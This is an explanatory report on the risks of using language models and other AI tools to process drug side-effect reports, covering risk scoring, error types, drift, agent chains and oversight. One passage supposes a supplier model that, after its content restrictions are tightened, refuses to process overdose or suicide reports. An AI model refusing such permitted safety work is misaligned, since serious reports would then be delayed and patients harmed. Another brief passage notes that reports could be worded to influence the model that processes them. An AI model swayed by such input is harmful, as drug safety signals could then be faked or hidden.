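The final score is a percentage of the maximum risk score. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and above 75% is Level IV (very high). A department deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points.

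Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, while a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, kept that division and added that people take part in quality assurance and can override the system at Levels I and II. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the directive was amended in June 2025, so anyone borrowing the rule should consult the current text.

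The deduction can lower a system's level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53% and is at Level III. If the department earns enough mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, which doesn't require a human to make the final decision. Departments earn mitigation points for consultation, privacy protection and audit trails, although none of these makes the system's answers more accurate.

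The questionnaire covers administrative decisions about a department's clients, so a drug company's total score would mean little. The data questions carry more points than the impact questions, and a tool that reads health records would probably get many points on the data questions for reasons unrelated to missed side effects. The impact questions, which cover how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse it, are still worth borrowing. So is the practice of completing the questionnaire twice. Departments fill it in at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, when they can check that the answers fit the system they built.

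The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a risk question, so a team that knows less about its system can end up with a lower risk level. In its AI risk plan, a drug company should instead treat an unknown as the worst plausible answer until somebody has looked into it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

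Failure mode and effects analysis is an engineering method that includes detectability. A team lists each way a process could fail and rates every failure on three scales, commonly from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure would happen, and detectability is how hard it would be to notice in time, with 10 the hardest. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The team works on the failures with the highest numbers first and rates each failure again after a fix.

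Under this method, removing the reviewer raises the risk rating even though the model makes as many mistakes as before. Suppose the example company rates a missed serious report 7 for severity and 4 for occurrence. If an assessor reads every report, detectability might be 3, and the product of the three ratings is 84. Without the assessor, detectability might be 9, and the product triples to 252.

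The weakness is that the method multiplies ranks, which are not quantities. A severity of 10 can be thousands of times worse than a severity of 5, but it only doubles the product. The table below uses invented figures to compare the product with the number of patients harmed.

| Failure | Severity × occurrence × detectability | Priority number | Errors a year | Patients harmed per error | Patients harmed a year |
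|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine report set aside as a duplicate | 5 × 3 × 8 | 120 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Serious report labelled non-serious | 7 × 4 × 9 | 252 | 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Real signal dismissed | 10 × 1 × 9 | 90 | 0.05 (one in 20 years) | 400 | 20 |

The dismissed signal has the lowest priority number but does by far the most harm, 100 times as much as the missed serious reports. If the company acted only on numbers above 100, it would do nothing about it. A dismissed signal is 4,000 times rarer than a missed serious report, which divides the priority number by four, but it harms 400,000 times as many patients each time, which multiplies the number by only about 1.4.

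A company can keep the method and avoid this problem by adding a rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needs its own safeguard, whatever the product of its three ranks. It should also record the ranks separately, since a product of 120 could come from a frequent nuisance or a rare disaster. Where it has estimates of frequency and harm, it should use those instead of ranks. Its estimates for the rarest events will be little better than guesses, which is a reason to give those events a safeguard whatever the estimate.

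### Three tasks side by side

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that nobody checks the output before it takes effect.

| | Removing duplicates | Judging seriousness | Dismissing signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that passes unseen | A genuine report set aside as a copy | A serious report labelled non-serious | A real signal that nobody evaluates |
| Model influence | High | High for the non-serious label | High |
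| Decision consequence | Low to medium | High | High |
| FDA model risk | Medium | High | High |
| Likelihood | Moderate, with some errors certain in a large database | 200 reports a year for every 1% of serious reports missed | Low, because there are far fewer signals than reports |
| Chance of noticing the error | Fair, if an analyst opens the group | Poor | Very poor |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, since the report stays in the database | Yes, but perhaps after the 15-day deadline | The file can be reopened, but harm in the meantime is permanent |

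Duplicate removal is the best candidate for running unchecked, but CIOMS's reassurance covers only duplicates that the tool misses. Wrongly merging reports about different patients is a worse error. If a hospital reports the same rare reaction in three women of similar age and the tool treats the three reports as one, a statistical screen that ignores reactions with fewer than three reports would miss the signal. A company could reduce that risk by having someone check the reports that the tool groups as duplicates for new medicines.

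The FDA matrix gives the other two tasks its top rating, high, but they need different safeguards. Errors in judging seriousness are common and each has a small effect, so a company can count them and set a limit. Wrongly dismissed signals are rare, so the company would have few to count until it was too late, and each one affects everyone who takes the medicine. New reports might raise the same signal again, but the tool might dismiss it again for the same reason.

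### Which tasks should always stay with people

The strictest view is that an expert must validate every output of an AI platform, as Thomas Carganico of PQE Group, a life sciences consulting firm, argues in R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance*. Carganico was speaking about the life sciences in general. In drug safety, the rule would end automated duplicate detection at the scale regulators now need, and the example company would have to read all 100,000 reports. Carganico also warns that AI is taking over the entry-level work through which people become experts, so there may be fewer experts to validate outputs.

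A narrower position would reserve a few decisions for people, regardless of the model's confidence. The decisions usually proposed are causality (whether the medicine caused the reaction), benefit-risk (whether a medicine's benefits still outweigh its harms) and any case in which the patient died. Canada's directive is similar in that a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, however well the system performs. The alternative is to base the amount of human review on measured performance. CIOMS leans towards this approach for monitoring. A company can start with people checking a high percentage of outputs, then have them check fewer, or less thoroughly, if the results remain good. CIOMS also notes that human review does not guarantee accuracy. It is more cautious about causality because the data may not include the clinical context, the pharmacology and other possible explanations.

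A model's confidence score is weak evidence for or against leaving its output unchecked, because a language model can state a wrong answer confidently. The score is useful only if the company has tested whether high scores go with correct answers. Error rates measured against reliable answers are stronger evidence for automation.

For causality, that reliable answer is often missing. The CIOMS study of a causality model measured how often it agreed with human assessors. Such a test can show that a model imitates assessors well, but not that it is better than they are, and the model may learn any blind spot they share. The same difficulty affects benefit-risk decisions, which also involve a value judgement about how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit. By contrast, the facts in a report usually settle whether a case is serious, at least for deaths and hospital stays.

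Reserving fatal cases for human assessors works only if those cases are identified first. If the classifier misses a patient's death, it will not pass the report to an assessor. The company would therefore need a separate check, such as a search of the outcome field and the narrative for any mention of death. Reading the reports this search finds should take little effort, and a mistake about one of them would be very hard to defend to an inspector.

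Measured performance is a reasonable basis for removing reviewers when the right answer is fairly clear, errors are common enough to measure, and someone can still correct them. Duplicate removal meets these conditions in most cases, and seriousness assessment partly meets them. Causality assessment, benefit-risk assessment and signal dismissal do not meet them yet. Permanently banning unreviewed AI from those three tasks would be hard to justify, though, because the models and the methods for testing them are improving quickly. The company could keep reviewers on these tasks and record what evidence would justify removing them, so that a later team doesn't remove them merely because the tool has caused no visible problems.

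## How errors in single outputs harm drug safety work

A case report is processed in many steps, each of which relies on the previous result being correct. A person who reads the report may notice that a date or a drug name makes no sense. If nobody reads it, a mistake made at intake can reach the regulator's database, where analysts count it with the rest of the data. CIOMS lists unrecorded side effects, events in the wrong category and missed signals as possible results. The errors that cause these problems differ in how they arise and in whether anyone could find them afterwards.

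### Side effects that never become case reports

A tool at intake decides whether a message mentions a side effect. Suppose a customer emails to ask for a refund and adds, "I stopped after a week because I couldn't keep food down." The tool might file the email as a complaint, because most of it is about money, and create no case report. The legal reporting period has started, since the company has the information, but nothing in its systems shows this. Later checks on case reports can't reveal the error, so somebody would have to sample the messages that didn't become case reports.

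Literature searches carry the same risk. *BioDEX* (2023) explains that companies design these searches to catch as much as possible because US regulators can impose heavy fines for missing reports. People then sort the results, mostly by hand, according to Glaser, Raghu and colleagues in *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*. A tool that sorted them without human review would discard articles that the search had deliberately let through.

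Published accuracy figures can mislead a company choosing such a tool. Vanderbilt Health's *AI finds drug safety signals in clinical notes* (2026) reports that researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to find immune-related side effects in notes from two US health systems and from Roche's trials. The model scored between 56% and 66% on F1, a measure that combines the share of real side effects a model finds with the share of its alerts that are right. An F1 of 80% might be enough for automated support of clinical decisions. A low F1 can come from misses or from false alarms, and in this test the model tended to produce false alarms.

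When no one checks a tool's output, the kind of error it makes matters more than its overall score. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review, cites a comparison in which a model found about 95% of side effects, but only about 15% of its alerts were right. Side effects were rare in those records (the figures imply about one patient visit in 90), so even a low rate of false alarms produced more false alerts than real ones. The model's F1 would be about 26%, far below GPT-4o's, even though it missed only about one side effect in 20. A company that chose its intake tool by F1 could therefore reject the one that loses the fewest reports.

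### Serious reports labelled non-serious

A classifier can miss a serious case when the fact that makes it serious appears in an unexpected form or place. A patient might say "they kept me in until the morning" and never use the word "hospital". Another might mention a seizure in the last line of a long email about packaging. Sometimes the fact arrives in a second message that the classifier treats as a new enquiry.

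If the woman called on 1 March, wrongly labelling her case non-serious would move the reporting deadline from 16 March (15 days) to 30 May (90 days). The company's tracking system calculates the deadline from the label, so it would record a report sent on 29 May as on time. A manager could therefore see a perfect compliance record in a year when the classifier missed hundreds of serious cases.

The delay also slows signal detection. If a regulator screens only pairs of a medicine and a reaction that have at least three reports, and hers is the third, analysts who could have seen the pair in March will not see it until June. Even then, an analyst who filters the database for serious cases will not find her report.

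There is little published evidence on how often language models make this mistake. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, reports that most studies have tested models on extracting facts from text and detecting signals, while work on processing case reports is only emerging.

### Wrong and vague codes

MedDRA has about 28,000 preferred terms, the level at which analysts usually count reactions. A tool normally codes a report by finding the phrase that describes the reaction and then matching it to a term, so an error in the first step carries over into the second. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) reports 95.1% accuracy for a language model that extracted side effects from official EU product information, and warns that matching the results to MedDRA can add errors. If the matching were also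 95% accurate, about 90% of the final codes would be right. Accuracy may be lower for patients' emails, which are less tidy than product information.

The review *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* reports that a model by Chaichulee and colleagues did better, coding free-text reaction reports with an F1 of about 99%, close to human performance. But that model assigned standard symptom codes, so the result may not carry over to all of MedDRA.

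*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes how the coding of reports about faulty medical devices can also vary with the person doing it. The FDA tells manufacturers to choose the most detailed code that fits from a list of 487, but earlier studies found that reports often had the wrong code. A company that trains a tool on its past reports may therefore train it to choose vague codes.

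A wrong code, such as *fall* for a patient who fainted, is fairly easy to spot on a second reading, but a vague code is harder to catch. An auditor might accept *liver disorder* for a case of liver failure, because liver failure is a liver disorder.

Suppose a medicine has 1,000 reports, and six of them describe liver failure. The database holds another 1,000,000 reports on other medicines, of which 2,000 mention liver failure. The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

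- 6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6% of the medicine's reports
- 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.2% of all other reports
- 0.6% ÷ 0.2% = 3

The ratio and the count would both stand out in a typical screen. Now suppose the tool codes four of the six as *liver disorder*. Two reports of liver failure remain, or 0.2%, and the ratio falls to 1, which means that liver failure makes up no larger a share of reports for this medicine than for others. The count of two is below the usual minimum of three, so the screen would not flag the pair whatever its ratio.

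The four reports are unlikely to stand out under the vague term. If *liver disorder* appeared in 0.8% of reports elsewhere and in eight of the medicine's reports before the error, the four extra reports would raise the ratio from 1 to only 1.5, below the cut-off of 2 that many screens use. A screen that groups related liver terms would recover some of the signal, but it would also mix liver failure with many milder problems. A check that every report reached the database would find nothing wrong, because all six patients' reports are there.

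### Invented, swapped and missing details

Language models produce text that is likely given what they have read, and a likely drug name is not always the one in the report. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, measured such errors on 210 Japanese case reports from the safety database of the drug company GSK. They trained mT5-xl, which is older and much smaller than current commercial models, to turn such reports into English narratives. Two drug safety experts compared each result with a checked human translation, and a more senior expert settled disagreements.

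The experts found errors in drug names in 59% of the translations, in side effects in 66%, and in dates or times in 60%. A single spelling mistake counted as an error, so many of these errors may have been harmless. On a separate five-point scale, about one translation in eight had errors serious enough to change how a reader would interpret the case. Some translations named a drug that the Japanese text did not mention, an error that an automatic comparison of the two texts can catch.

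If a tool confuses hydroxyzine, which relieves itching and anxiety, with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, one medicine loses a report of its side effect and the other gains a report of a reaction it did not cause. A swapped name can also keep a report out of a company's database. GSK accepts a report into its database only if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected GSK product. If the tool replaces the GSK product with a competitor's, the report fails the last condition, and GSK may set it aside as another company's responsibility.

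A tool can also list a patient's medicines correctly but mark the wrong one as the suspect. Many patients take several, and the reporter states which one they suspect. If the woman in Lyon also took a sleeping pill, the tool might record the pill as the suspect and the blood pressure tablet as another medicine she was taking. Both names are in the source, so comparing names would not reveal the mistake.

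An omitted fact is harder to notice than an invented one, because a reader can question only what is on the page. Suppose the woman stopped the tablet and felt well, then fainted again after restarting it. The second faint is the best evidence in the case that the tablet was responsible. A summary that left it out would still read smoothly, and an assessor would probably rate the link as weaker. Hakim and colleagues recorded missing information about causality and missing batch numbers among the errors, and rated 10% of the translations as so incomplete that the interpretation would change. Without batch numbers, a company might treat reactions as unrelated when one contaminated batch had caused them all.

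The GPT-4 trial in the CIOMS report gives a rough idea of how many such errors would enter a database. People corrected about 3.5% of the data points. If those errors had been left in and spread evenly across cases, about nine in ten cases would have contained at least one, although many of the errors would have been trivial.

### Different patients merged into one

A signal often consists of several similar patients with the same reaction to the same medicine, so a duplicate detector is most likely to merge reports of different patients when those reports could together reveal a signal. Reports from one hospital are especially at risk because a pharmacist who fills in the same form each time will describe different patients in nearly the same words.

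In the liver failure example, suppose that three of the six reports come from one hospital and the tool treats them as copies of a single report. Four reports remain among 998, and the ratio falls from 3 to 2. The pair might still pass the screen, but an analyst with a long list would probably reach it later. If a vague code then hides two more reports, the count drops to two and the pair disappears from the list.

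Merging can also lose facts about a single patient, even when the reports really are duplicates. The woman in Lyon and her doctor may both report her fainting, but only the doctor may mention the night in hospital. If the tool keeps her version as the reference and nobody copies the hospital stay across, the remaining report may look non-serious.

A missed duplicate has the opposite effect. If two patients with liver failure each appear three times, the medicine seems to have six cases, and analysts may spend days on a signal that rests on two people. They usually discover the error when they read the reports. An error that hides a signal is harder to catch because nothing prompts analysts to read the reports.

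### Signals dismissed for the wrong reason

A tool that triages signals checks for reasons to close them, such as the reaction already being on the label, the patients' illness explaining it, or another medicine they took being to blame. Each reason can be generally valid but wrong in a particular case. Liver failure in patients with hepatitis may well come from the hepatitis, but a medicine that makes hepatitis worse would produce the same reports.

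A subtler mistake is to treat a lack of evidence as reassurance. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of how language models judge whether a medicine has injured the liver, warns that a model without access to outside records can do this. If the liver failure signal involved a new medicine, a tool might close it after finding no published cases, even though nobody had yet had time to publish any. An experienced assessor would give the empty search little weight.

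A written reason for wrongly dismissing a signal makes the error last, because anyone who opens the file later will find a fluent explanation that looks like the result of an evaluation. If the unchecked dismissal entered a knowledge base of past signal reviews, one of the uses on EMA's list, it could count as evidence against the signal when new reports arrived.

### Different answers to the same report

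Regulated software normally has to give the same output for the same input every time, so that a company can test it once and rely on the result. Dietrich and Hollstein (2025) examined whether language models meet that standard in *Performance and Reproducibility of Large Language Models in Named Entity Recognition*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several models that a company can run on its own computers to find seven kinds of medical information in text and link related items. Neither GPT model gave reproducible results, although OpenAI had by then released versions meant to give more consistent output.

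Accuracy was less of a problem. Without any examples to learn from, GPT-4 found the information about as well as T5 Base, a small older model that the researchers had trained for the task. But T5 Base was significantly better at recognising combinations, such as which product went with which event, and signal detection counts those combinations. Dietrich and Hollstein recommended using GPT to propose labels for training data, which a company could then use to build its own smaller model.

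*AE-GPT* also found that training for the task can matter more than general ability. GPT-3.5's F1 score for identifying nervous-system reactions in US reports of side effects after flu vaccination rose from 0.21 to 0.73 after the researchers trained it on similar reports. GPT-4 scored 0.46 without that training. An answer counted as correct only if the model marked exactly the same words as a human, so a score of 0.46 does not mean that GPT-4 overlooked half the reactions. All these models are several generations old, and current ones would probably be more accurate. A company has to test separately whether current models give the same output each time for the same input.

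*A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data* reports an experiment in which researchers ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on the same clinical notes, about six weeks apart, with the same instructions and randomness set to zero. The two runs agreed on 91.3% of the key facts, such as tumour stage. The researchers considered this stable, which may be fair for a research project, but it would be awkward for the example company. An inspector might rerun the classifier on a late report and get the label "serious", and the company would then have to explain why its own run had given a different label.

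The review of language models in pharmacovigilance found that models were more reproducible when they extracted facts or sorted texts into fixed categories than when they interpreted pharmacology or judged causality. It concluded that the evidence supports using them as supervised assistants more than as autonomous agents. However, most of the studies it covered were proofs of concept, so they provide little evidence about how a mature system with its own safeguards would perform.

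### Random and systematic errors

Random errors are equally likely in any report, while systematic errors occur every time in a particular kind of report. This difference can matter more than the error rate, as the liver failure example shows with different types of error. The counts are averages.

| Error | Liver failure reports for the medicine (of 1,000) | Liver failure reports elsewhere (of 1,000,000) | Ratio |
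|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2,000 | 3 |
| Tool misses one in three at random, for all medicines | 4 | 1,333 | 3 |
| Tool wrongly adds liver failure to 2 in every 1,000 reports | 8 | 4,000 | 2 |
| Tool gives a vague code to four of this medicine's six | 2 | 2,000 | 1 |

Random misses leave the ratio at 3 because they shrink both shares equally, but they reduce the count, which makes the signal weaker and slower to appear. If the tool misses one report in three, there is about a 10% chance that it will record fewer than three of the six. If it misses one in ten, the chance is about one in 800. The risk also falls as reports accumulate. Once the medicine has 12 reports of liver failure, even a tool that misses a third of them will almost certainly record at least three.

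False alarms pull the ratio towards 1 because they add the same share of false cases to every medicine. The tendency towards false alarms that Vanderbilt Health describes would therefore make real signals in a database look smaller, even though no real case went missing.

Collecting more reports does not correct a systematic error. Suppose a medicine is sold mainly in one country, where doctors use a local phrase for liver failure that the AI tool always codes as *liver disorder*. Every new report using that phrase would be miscoded too, and the signal for liver failure would appear only if some doctors described the reaction differently.

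A company that judged these tools only on overall accuracy would choose the one that loses the signal. That tool gives a vague code to four reports but codes the other 2,002 of the database's 2,006 liver failure reports correctly, which is 99.8%. The tool that misses one report in three records only 67% of them, but it will usually keep the signal.

### Languages and patient groups

Language is a likely source of systematic error, because language models are trained on much more text in some languages than in others. Hakim and colleagues gave three models the same training on case reports, and only mT5-xl became good enough at translating Japanese. They attributed this to the amount of Japanese in the models' earlier training, although one of the two weaker models had been built for Japanese. A company therefore can't safely assume that a model works in a language because its supplier says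 it does.

Patients' social circumstances may also affect a model's answers. In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) gave two models 1,000 reports on adult cancer patients from FAERS, the FDA's database, and asked whether the reported side effect would happen. They repeated the question with 25 irrelevant details added, such as the patient's education, housing or religion. When the prompt also cast GPT-4o as a general practitioner, it was right for 76.3% of patients described as homeless and 51.8% of those described as homeowners. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a smaller model adapted to medicine, was right for 73.7% of patients with less than a high school education and 45.9% of those with a postgraduate degree.

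Surprisingly, the models seem to do better for disadvantaged patients, but this is a result of the study's design. Every patient in the data had experienced the side effect, so the right answer was always yes, and accuracy is the share of times the model said yes. The models predicted more harm in poorer patients, and some of their explanations made this explicit. One suggested that a college graduate would be less likely to fall because of better "cognitive function and awareness".

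The test's instructions also pushed the models towards this result. They stated that the answer without the added detail was yes, then told the model to reconsider in light of that detail, which could reasonably suggest that the detail mattered. Nor did the test involve processing case reports, where the side effect has already happened and the tool only has to record it. Liu and colleagues have shown that irrelevant details can change a model's answer when the prompt tells it to consider them, but not that a classifier would treat a homeowner's report as less serious. That remains possible, and a company can easily check by changing such details in its own reports and comparing the labels.

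CIOMS wants companies to assess whether an AI system could serve particular groups poorly. An average miss rate can hide such a group. Suppose that 1,000 of the example company's 20,000 serious reports are in one language, and that its classifier misses 20% of those but only 1% of the rest. It would miss 200 reports in that language and 190 of the others. The overall miss rate would be just under 2%, which might look acceptable, but more than half of the missed reports would be in that language. If a medicine were sold mainly to speakers of that language, its side effects could take much longer to detect.

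## How failures build up around the model

The errors described so far could all be present on the day a tool goes live. Others develop later, as the reports, software and staff around the model change, and people would seldom find them by reading a single output.

### New medicines and new reporting channels

Drift occurs when a tool performs worse because its inputs or the world have changed since testing. According to *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026), drift can invalidate a clinical model even if the model did well in its developers' own tests.

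For the example company, the most likely cause is a new medicine. Suppose the company has mostly sold blood pressure tablets and now launches a cancer drug that can inflame the bowel. Patients will report diarrhoea. In the company's test reports, diarrhoea was nearly always harmless, so the test did not show whether the model could recognise the dangerous kind.

A new reporting channel can have the same effect. If the company launches an app whose text box holds 500 characters, the model never receives a patient's mention of a seizure at the end of a long message. Its label is then wrong for the patient, even though it is correct for the text the model received.

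A model's inputs can also disappear. When Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues rebuilt the duplicate detector for VigiBase, they had to drop patients' initials because the database no longer held them (*A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, 2025). CIOMS lists other changes that may require a different model, such as a move from medicines to vaccines, a revised medical dictionary or new regulations.

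### A pandemic surge

A mass vaccination campaign changes the reports abruptly. Figures in *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Durand, Dogné and colleagues, 2023) add up to about 1.3 million European reports on five vaccines by the end of May 2022, less than 18 months after the EU authorised the first.

Vaccination campaigns also made reports about different people look like duplicates to the old VigiBase detector. It treated a shared rare feature as stronger evidence of duplication than a shared common one, and it judged rarity by worldwide figures. During a campaign, thousands of people in one country receive the same vaccine in the same weeks and report the same fever, so features that were common there could still count as rare. Barrett and colleagues say that this led to many wrong matches for some countries. In their own tests, only 41% of the pairs that the old method flagged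 were true duplicates, compared with 92% for vaccines and 54% for medicines under the new method. However, they left out Covid-19 vaccine reports because these were too numerous and unusual, so the results do not show how the new method would perform in another pandemic.

The Swedish Medical Products Agency's seriousness classifier has the same gap. Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues tested it on 3,443 reports from the first half of 2021, excluding those on Covid-19 vaccines (*BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, 2023). The classifier found 66% of the serious reports. It also found 66% in a separate set of 200, where two experienced assessors found 74% and 77%. A company with a newer model could learn more by running it on old Covid-19 reports.

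Evidence from hospitals is mixed. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that a widely used sepsis tool produced extra alerts early in the pandemic, and *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* notes that models predicting deaths also got worse. But *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a hospital tool for blood cultures (tests for bacteria in the blood) that stayed stable for a year from October 2021, despite never having been trained on Covid-19 patients.

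Suppose a surge triples the example company's reports to 300,000 a year, of which 30,000 are serious. If the model misses 1% of serious reports and wrongly labels 5% of the others serious, the assessors' queue grows from about 23,800 reports to 43,200. A manager may be tempted to shorten the queue by making the model stricter about what counts as serious, but the model would then miss more serious reports without anyone noticing.

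A surge in reports also distorts statistical screening. If headache appears in 2% of a heart drug's reports and in 1% of a million reports on other products, the proportional reporting ratio is 2. If another million reports then arrive for a vaccine, and 5% of them mention headache, the share among other products rises to 3%. The ratio falls to 0.67 and the signal disappears, although every report is correct. *Optimizing Signal Management in a Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (Dong, Bate and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite problem, in which an extreme rise in reports brings more statistical signals for analysts to sort.

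### Supplier updates and outages

A company that uses a supplier's language model over the internet may not control which version it gets. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the company's software still sends the same requests and receives labels in the same format. Suppose the new version misses 4% of 20,000 serious reports a year instead of 1%. The company would miss 600 more each year, but ordinary variation could hide the drop from 19,800 to 19,200 in the number reaching assessors. CIOMS suggests testing a system on inputs with known answers each time it changes, but a company that isn't told about changes would have to run that test on a schedule.

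A supplier may also tighten the model's content restrictions. If the model then refused to process reports of overdoses or suicide attempts, and the company's software treated a missing answer as "non-serious", some of the most serious reports would go into the 90-day queue.

A partial outage is more dangerous than a complete one because it is harder to notice. If the link to the French mailbox fails without an error message, the number of reports received falls slightly, and the company may take it for a quiet month. In a complete outage, about 820 reports would pile up in three days, some 160 of them serious, but staff would still have time to meet the 15-day deadline.

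### Chains of AI agents

Some systems divide the work among AI agents, programs that each do one task and pass on the result. One might translate a message, and others might extract the facts, code the reaction, judge seriousness and write the narrative. If each of the five were right 98% of the time and their errors were unrelated, about 90% of cases would have no mistakes.

In a chain of agents, though, one error can make every later step wrong. Suppose the first agent translates "they kept me in overnight" as "I stayed in overnight". The translation no longer implies a hospital stay, so the next agents record an event at home, label it non-serious and write a narrative to match. A sixth agent that compares the narrative with the database fields finds that they agree. Only a comparison with the patient's original words would reveal the mistake. CIOMS suggests contingency plans for failures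 in such systems but gives no failure rates.

### Errors that companies and regulators share

A regulator that screens incoming reports can catch some of a company's mistakes, provided it does not make the same ones. Suppose the example company mislabels 200 serious reports and sends them all to a regulator. If the regulator's tool made unrelated errors and caught 90% of the mislabeled reports, it would miss 20. If both tools used the same language model and made the same errors, the regulator could miss all 200. Similarly, if five manufacturers of one medicine buy the same software, all five may give a reaction the same vague code, and comparing their data would not reveal the problem.

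This argument is based on how such tools work, and no recorded incident supports it. In an interview, Olivia Friett asked Crystal Allard of the software supplier Veeva who is accountable if something goes wrong when companies and regulators rely on similar tools. Allard replied that companies are responsible for submitting correct data and the FDA for its own decisions. That answer assigns responsibility, but it would not help anyone find an error that their tools share. CIOMS gives more practical advice on testing. If a language model grades the output, it should ideally be a different model from the one that produced it.

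### Retraining on unreviewed labels

Companies can counter drift by retraining a model on recent reports. At the example company, most recent labels would come from the model. If it has labelled every report containing the phrase "they kept me in until the morning" as non-serious, retraining on those labels will reinforce the mistake.

Assessors read only the reports the model labels serious, so they correct its false alarms but not the serious cases it misses. Each round of retraining therefore pushes the model further towards "non-serious". The model would score very well on tests drawn from the same database, since they would mostly compare it with its own earlier answers.

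Bergman and colleagues concluded that a person still had to handle each case, partly to supply correct labels for retraining. Human labels can still be biased. The Swedish agency upgrades a report if an assessor finds it serious but never downgrades one that arrived as serious, so some non-serious reports in its data are labelled serious. The example company could retrain only on reports that people have labelled, including a random sample of those the model classified as non-serious.

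### False and manipulated reports

Members of the public can report side effects, so someone with a grievance or a commercial interest can submit false reports, and AI makes it easy to write many that differ in wording. Enough of them could create a signal for a harmless medicine or hide a real one. Someone could also word a report to influence the model that processes it. A person reading a batch of such reports might find them odd, but a tool that checks each one separately would miss the pattern. Strict filters could reject genuine reports, which can also arrive in bursts with similar wording, for instance after news coverage.

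### Black swans

The most important report a company receives may describe a harm that nobody has seen before. In *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*, Kjoersvik and Bate (2022) use Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" for an unexpected signal that greatly changes the balance of a medicine's benefits and risks, and that some people later feel should have been found sooner. A model learns from past data, so it may treat the first signs of such a harm as noise.

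Kjoersvik and Bate think good design can largely overcome this, because many medical surprises produce ordinary-looking data. Reports linking RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, to a bowel obstruction were unusual only in number. Doctors doubted that cisapride, a stomach drug, could disturb the heart's rhythm, but the disturbance was well known and easy to code. Practolol, a heart drug, was a harder case because it caused a new syndrome affecting the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen, and the reports were vague. With silicone breast implants and autoimmune-like disorders, reports came late or not at all, so no tool for processing them could have helped.

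The practolol case counts against the example company's design, because early reports of sore, dry eyes would have gone into the unread queue with a correct non-serious label. Kjoersvik and Bate also warn that an error-checking tool could hide a new harm by "correcting" an extreme dose that was accurate. Their remedies include letting the model decline to answer and pass the report to a person, running a second method that works differently, and never leaving out awkward data to make the model's task easier.

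They offer no experiment, and both work for large drug companies. But they set a sensible standard, that signal detection should work at least as well as it would after manual processing, which has not always caught new harms early either.

CIOMS adopted the term in 2025 but did not test the argument. It did add the useful advice that companies should normally test signal detection on historical signals instead of well-known reactions, because the two produce different reporting patterns. A good score on well-known reactions is therefore only weak evidence that a system will detect new ones.

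A harder case than most of the 2022 examples arose during the pandemic, when some people who received AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine developed blood clots together with a low platelet count. Durand and colleagues explain that this combination was not on EMA's watch list and had no agreed definition or known background rate. On 7 March 2021, Austria's medicines agency alerted other regulators to unusual clots. EMA's wider review then identified the combination, and doctors and the public had a warning by 24 March.

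A seriousness classifier would probably have labelled those cases correctly, since blood clots usually put people in hospital. But a tool that recorded the clot and dropped the platelet count as a routine laboratory value would have removed the detail that made the cases new. Current language models have far more medical knowledge than those of 2022 and may recognise a rare syndrome, but they cannot have learned about a condition that doctors have not yet described.

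### Staff who can no longer take the work back

CIOMS expects automation to make the drug safety workforce smaller, less varied and less experienced, and compares the effect to moving work offshore, but gives no measurements. If reading a report takes ten minutes, the example company's roughly 76,000 unread reports represent the work of about eight full-time people. Two years after launch, most of those people may have left or changed jobs. The remaining assessors see only the reports that the model labels serious, so they get little practice with the borderline cases they would have to judge if the tool failed.

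CIOMS has firmer evidence about attention than about skill. It cites research showing that people miss rare errors more often than frequent ones. With a 1% miss rate, only about one unread report in 400 would be a mislabelled serious case, so a reviewer could easily overlook it. Too many false alarms can also lead to mistakes. Barrett and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which assessors overwhelmed by false matches misclassified some duplicates.

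Neither finding shows that safety staff lose their judgement after years without practice. The company could test for this by having them classify a fixed set of reports before launch and a comparable set each year afterwards.

### What people would notice

In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study of AI in healthcare, participants considered routine audits of AI outputs critical but poorly specified. One clinician's rule of thumb was to keep checking 10% of images. *From emergence to recoverability*, a paper on health software, proposes tracking how hidden a failure is, how far it spreads and how quickly people can recover. The table gives estimates of how hidden each failure would be at the example company if nobody audited the outputs.

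| Failure | First visible sign | When | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine or channel | An unusual share of serious labels for that medicine or channel | Weeks, if someone breaks down the figures | Data team |
| Pandemic surge | A longer queue, but no sign of the extra misses | Days | Assessors |
| Silent supplier update | A small step in the number of serious labels | Weeks, or never | Data team, or an inspector who reruns old reports |
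| Complete outage | Processing stops | Minutes | IT staff |
| Partial outage | Fewer reports from one source | Weeks | The local office that forwards them |
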